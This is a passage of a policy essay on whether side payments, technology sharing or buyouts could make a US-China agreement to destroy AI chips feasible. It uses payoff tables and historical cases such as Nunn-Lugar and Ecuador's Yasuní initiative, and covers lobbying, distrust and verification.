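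Governments could avoid the problem by offering every owner the same price, whatever its nationality, and deducting that payment from any later award. Equal treatment would add most to the total cost in countries where local companies own most of the chips, and little where foreign investors protected by treaties own nearly all of them, because there would be few local owners to pay.

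## Whether payment would make an agreement more likely

Even where no court would require compensation, a government might offer it to persuade another country to agree. The offer works only if the paying government values the reduction in chips enough to cover the other side's loss and both sides trust the promise.

### When a country has reason to join

A country has reason to join an agreement if its security gain plus any side payment exceeds its economic loss, all measured against staying out. The security gain is the value the country places on being safer, including from knowing that its rival has fewer chips. The economic loss is the total loss to its companies and taxpayers. Compensation from a government to its own companies doesn't change that total, because the money stays in the country.

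Suppose a cut would bring the United States a security gain of 80 and an economic loss of 100, while China would gain 50 and lose 20. Without a payment, China would be 30 better off, but the United States would be 20 worse off and would refuse. If China paid the United States 25, each country would be 5 better off. Any payment between 20 and 30 would make both willing to agree.

In this example, the money goes to the country with more chips, though the result depends on the numbers chosen. This is the reverse of Nunn-Lugar, in which the United States paid poorer countries to give up weapons.

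| Situation | US gain and loss | China's gain and loss | Payment that makes both willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 and 100 | 50 and 20 | China pays 20 to 30 |
| The US fears AI more | 110 and 100 | 50 and 20 | None needed |
| The US fears AI more and China fears it less | 110 and 100 | 15 and 20 | The US pays 5 to 10 |
| Both fear AI less | 70 and 100 | 40 and 20 | No payment works |

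In the last row, the two countries together would lose 10 more than they gained, so neither could compensate the other and still be better off.

Negotiators could also change the size of each country's cut. In the original example, suppose the United States destroyed only 80% as many chips as planned. Its loss would fall to 80, equal to its gain. China would feel less safe, so its gain might fall from 50 to 40, but it would still be 20 better off. A very small payment to the United States would then be enough. But China might object to an agreement that widened the American lead.

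### Which country would lose more

The United States would lose far more computing capacity than China from an equal percentage cut, because it has received about 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 and China only about 10%. The gap is growing, with the American share reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News, citing Epoch AI's research. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

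China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured by number of chips. Its average chip is therefore a little over half as powerful as the world average, and an agreement that counted chips instead of capacity would misstate what each side was giving up. American companies also earn more from their chips. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

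By the earlier estimates, destroying half the chips in each country would cost American owners about $200 billion and Chinese owners less than $30 billion. If China covered a fifth of the American loss, as in the example, it would pay $40 billion, more than its own destroyed chips were worth. Chinese leaders would find it very hard to justify sending that much money to a richer rival.

China could instead offer, for example, a guaranteed supply of rare earths, the metals that many magnets and electronics need. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay criticizing Plan A, lists rare earths, batteries and solar panels among the industries in which China leads the United States. A guaranteed supply might be worth tens of billions of dollars to American manufacturers and cost China much less, but it would not help the companies that gave up chips unless Congress compensated them separately.

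### Why a promise to pay may fail

The country that receives the money might leave the agreement and rebuild. Suppose the American net loss of 20 builds up at 4 a year for five years. If China paid 25 at the start, the United States could quit after one year, having received 25 and lost only 4, and start buying chips again. If China instead paid 5 at the end of each year, after inspectors had counted the chips, the United States would gain 1 each year it stayed and forfeit the later payments if it left.

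Annual payments create the opposite risk, because China could stop paying after the American chips were gone. The United States would still have some protection, since it could buy new chips. Ukraine had no such option when Russia broke its security promises, because its warheads had left the country. Keeping chip factories open therefore makes early payment risky for the payer, since the recipient could rebuild, but it also protects the recipient if payments stop. Closing the factories, as Krueger proposes, would weaken that protection by making rebuilding harder. The payer could make up for this by depositing the money in advance with a neutral bank, which would release it in stages.

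Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If American negotiators claimed a loss of 120 instead of 100, they would have to demand at least 40. China would refuse to pay more than 30, and the talks could collapse even though a payment of 25 would have suited both countries. China could cause the same failure by understating how much it values safety. Negotiators can check a claim about chips against market prices, but the value a government places on security has no market price, so it is easier to misstate. A country that expects payment might also buy extra chips before a deal to increase its claim.

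### Sharing technology instead of paying

A leading country that pays a rival to stop competing has less reason to keep paying over time, because the rival falls further behind and its threat to start racing again weakens. The leader can then end the payments at little risk, and a rival that foresees this will not agree to stop competing.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes sharing technology instead of cash. In the paper's mathematical model, two countries compete over a technology that benefits its owner but creates risks for everyone. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Those discoveries keep the rival capable enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. This gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain, which it would not have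 if it paid cash. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

It does not work for every pair of countries. In the model, when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a leader far ahead has little to fear from its rival's threat, while a rival close behind would rather try to win.

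Wang puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months. It is hard to say whether that lead falls in the workable range, because the model's results can't be converted directly into months. China is much further behind in computing capacity, which could eventually make its threat to resume racing less convincing.

Chip cuts also differ from the model because both countries would give something up, and the leader would give up more. The United States might therefore be the one that needs persuading, and China would then have to share what it does well, such as battery manufacturing. In return, the United States could share medical discoveries fairly safely, but sharing a better training method would let China do more with its remaining chips and offset part of the cut.

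### Buying something in order to leave it unused

Some countries may stay out of an agreement and profit from it. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) studies this problem for fossil fuels. When a group of countries cuts its coal use, other countries burn more because the world price falls, and when the group cuts its mining, they mine more because the price rises. Harstad proposes that the group buy coal deposits in countries outside it and leave them in the ground, so that those countries cannot mine that coal when the price rises.

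A cut in AI chips could cause the same problem. With fewer chips in the United States and China, chip rents would rise and data centers elsewhere would become more profitable. The two governments could buy the chips in other countries, preferably before announcing the cut. If rents doubled, an owner who would have accepted $16,000 for a chip might want $32,000.

Unlike coal deposits, however, chips can be replaced after a country sells them. A chip factory, or the right to buy its output, is more like a coal deposit. An agreement that bought up the spare capacity of the few advanced factories and left it idle would fit Harstad's theory much better than one that bought chips in dozens of countries.

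In 2007, Ecuador's government under President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion, roughly half the oil's estimated value. The plan asked for about $350 million a year for ten years, according to Rickerby, Estes and colleagues. Contributors would receive certificates for the carbon dioxide emissions they had prevented, intended for use in the EU's carbon market. Harstad told Mongabay (2012) that his research had strengthened his belief in such projects.

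In April 2013, the project's manager said it had raised almost $337 million, about a tenth of its goal (Ecuador Times, *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million*, 2013). But by August only about $13 million had arrived in cash, mostly from private donors and the United Nations (Mongabay, 2013). That was less than 0.4% of the goal. Correa, who said "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS, 2013), ended the plan that month and opened the area to drilling.

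One explanation is that every country would benefit from lower emissions whether or not it paid, so each could leave others to pay. The offer also resembled a threat, which Michigan Public (2013) summed up as "Pay us or we'll shoot the trees," and a government that gives in to one such threat may invite more.

The value of the oil was also uncertain. If $3.6 billion was half its value, the total was about $7.2 billion. But when Correa gave up the plan, he said drilling would bring in $18 billion to fight poverty. Oil prices had changed, and the two figures may measure different things. Even so, a contributor would have struggled to know how much Ecuador was giving up.

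The case counts most strongly against a voluntary world fund for buying chips in smaller countries, because such a fund would have the same problem with contributors. It is weaker evidence about a deal between the United States and China, because with only two parties, neither can expect someone else to pay, and a refusal may end the deal. Payment has worked better when there were a few committed payers, as with American aid to Ukraine and the Multilateral Fund.

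Ecuadorians voted in a 2023 referendum to stop the drilling, even without receiving the $3.6 billion. Enough voters were willing to give up the income to protect the park, which a model based only on payments from abroad would not have accounted for.

### What smaller countries might want

There is no agreement if the United States and China refuse to join, but the cut can go ahead without a small country. Suppose a small country would gain 5 in security whether or not it joins, and would lose 3 by surrendering its chips. It does better by staying out, so it will want a payment of at least 3 to join.

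*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), combines an incentive to join with a penalty for staying out. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and stopping nonmembers from undermining either effort. The countries that gain most from AI would fund the benefits, partly to compensate the others for the burden of regulation. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. If that access were worth 4 to the small country in the example, the threat of losing it would be enough without any payment.

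O'Keefe's proposal regulates AI instead of destroying chips, so members would have more benefits to share than after a deep cut. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish sharing resources, access and profits. Sharing resources could mean giving a country its own chips, which would work against a cut. Access to models in supervised data centers would fit a cut better. A share of profits would suit a country that wanted to choose what to buy.

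O'Keefe warns that a badly designed program could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. He also notes that many people in poorer countries think the International Atomic Energy Agency's benefit programs have delivered less than they promised, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Funding is another weakness, since arms control agencies have often been short of money.

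Plan A would also offer other countries data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. That seems too confident, since Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to the supply of advanced chips, and the agreement would need both governments to control what their companies sell.

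### Companies and legislators

A payment from China to the United States would go to the government, but American companies would lose the chips. Those companies could lobby Congress against the deal unless the government passed enough of the money on to them. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. Five hyperscalers own most of the chips, so each would lose a lot and can afford to lobby. A cut would protect far more people, but each of them has less reason to organize.

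Compensation could reduce this opposition, as it did among Germany's coal companies. A neocloud that rents out ordinary chips might accept the market price for them, particularly if it expected them to become obsolete soon. A lender might support a deal that repaid its loan. Such companies would have less reason to join a campaign led by the largest AI developers.

Those developers might refuse the same offer because they value their chips for what the chips could help them build. Suppose a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of creating a business worth $2 trillion, which makes the prospect worth $400 billion. If a cut delayed the business by ten years, the prospect would be worth only about $200 billion today, at a discount rate of 7% a year. A payment of $50 billion for the company's chips would cover only about a quarter of that loss. The government could legally take the chips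 anyway, but the company would still have good reason to spend heavily to prevent the deal.

A cut that applied equally to every developer would at least preserve each company's position relative to its rivals, and a company that was falling behind might even welcome the pause. Chipmakers would be harder to satisfy. Nvidia, one of the industry's most effective lobbyists, would lose future sales but have relatively few chips of its own to surrender, so a program that paid only for surrendered chips would give it almost no compensation.

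Companies sometimes support a treaty without compensation if their country's staying out would cost them more. The American chemical industry backed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. But the industry had to accept inspections and paperwork, a much smaller burden than giving up half its equipment.

Compensation could also reduce political support for the agreement. On the earlier estimate, a buyout of half the chips in the United States would send about $140 billion to the five hyperscalers, and opponents of an AI bailout would object. Members of Congress complained about Nunn-Lugar when it spent less than $500 million a year, so a large American payment to China would probably face far more resistance. China's leaders have more control over their companies, but even they would have to explain why China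 was paying the United States.

### Whether fear would be enough

Plan A relies on shared fear instead of a cash payment between the United States and China. In its scenario, both governments worry that AI is moving too fast and might escape control. China also fears losing the race, so it prefers an enforced tie, according to Astral Codex Ten. The account of why the United States agrees is weaker, because the scenario assumes that the country makes wise choices, and only other countries' responses are meant as realistic predictions. In the original example, however, the United States is the country that refuses.

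*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also questions whether China would want a deal. Its author is unsure that China will fall behind, or that a lead of perhaps eight months would let the United States dominate China. Even if that danger were real, Chinese leaders, who govern a rising power, might not see it, and so might not accept the extremely intrusive inspections a deal would require.

One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but said the United States would then have more. In the model, if China's gain fell from 50 to 25, it would be only 5 better off after its loss of 20, so it could pay the United States at most 5. The American gain would have to rise from 80 to at least 95 for a deal to remain possible. Fear of a closer race might raise the American gain that much, but it might also persuade the United States to buy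 more chips.

The critic also objects that Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centers creates a definite new danger to protect against an uncertain one. China might expect to suffer less from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips, and an American president who foresaw this could refuse to sign. A side payment would do little to ease this fear, since no plausible sum would make up for losing much of a country's economy.

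The US-China talks in late 2026 did not test any of these bargains, because the announced results included no limits on chip holdings, no compensation, and no payment from one country to the other. The November understanding was about keeping humans in control of weapons, which costs companies almost nothing, so the governments could agree to it without deciding who would pay. The new channel for AI incidents may build some trust, but before negotiating over chips, each side would first have to tell the other how many it has.

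### When money would decide the outcome

A payment determines whether the two countries agree only when their combined gains would exceed their combined losses but one of them would still be worse off. If a serious AI accident led both countries to value safety 30% more, the American gain in the original example would rise from 80 to 104, and the United States would accept the cut without payment from China.

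Distrust can make payment useless, because each country may think the other might cheat and leave it with the economic loss but no security gain.

| Chance that the other side cheats | US result before payment | China's result before payment | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| 5% | −24 | +27.5 | +3.5 |
| 10% | −28 | +25 | −3 |
| 40% | −52 | +10 | −42 |

In this example, once the chance of cheating rises above about 8%, no side payment can make both countries willing to agree, but better inspections could. Reducing the chance from 10% to 5% would add 6.5 to the combined result, so if the inspections cost 3, the countries would still have a small gain to divide.

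Verification would probably be a serious problem because China's holdings are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity. If China declared only the other two-thirds and destroyed half of that, it would keep two-thirds of its total capacity instead of half. American negotiators who suspected this would want a better count before discussing a price.
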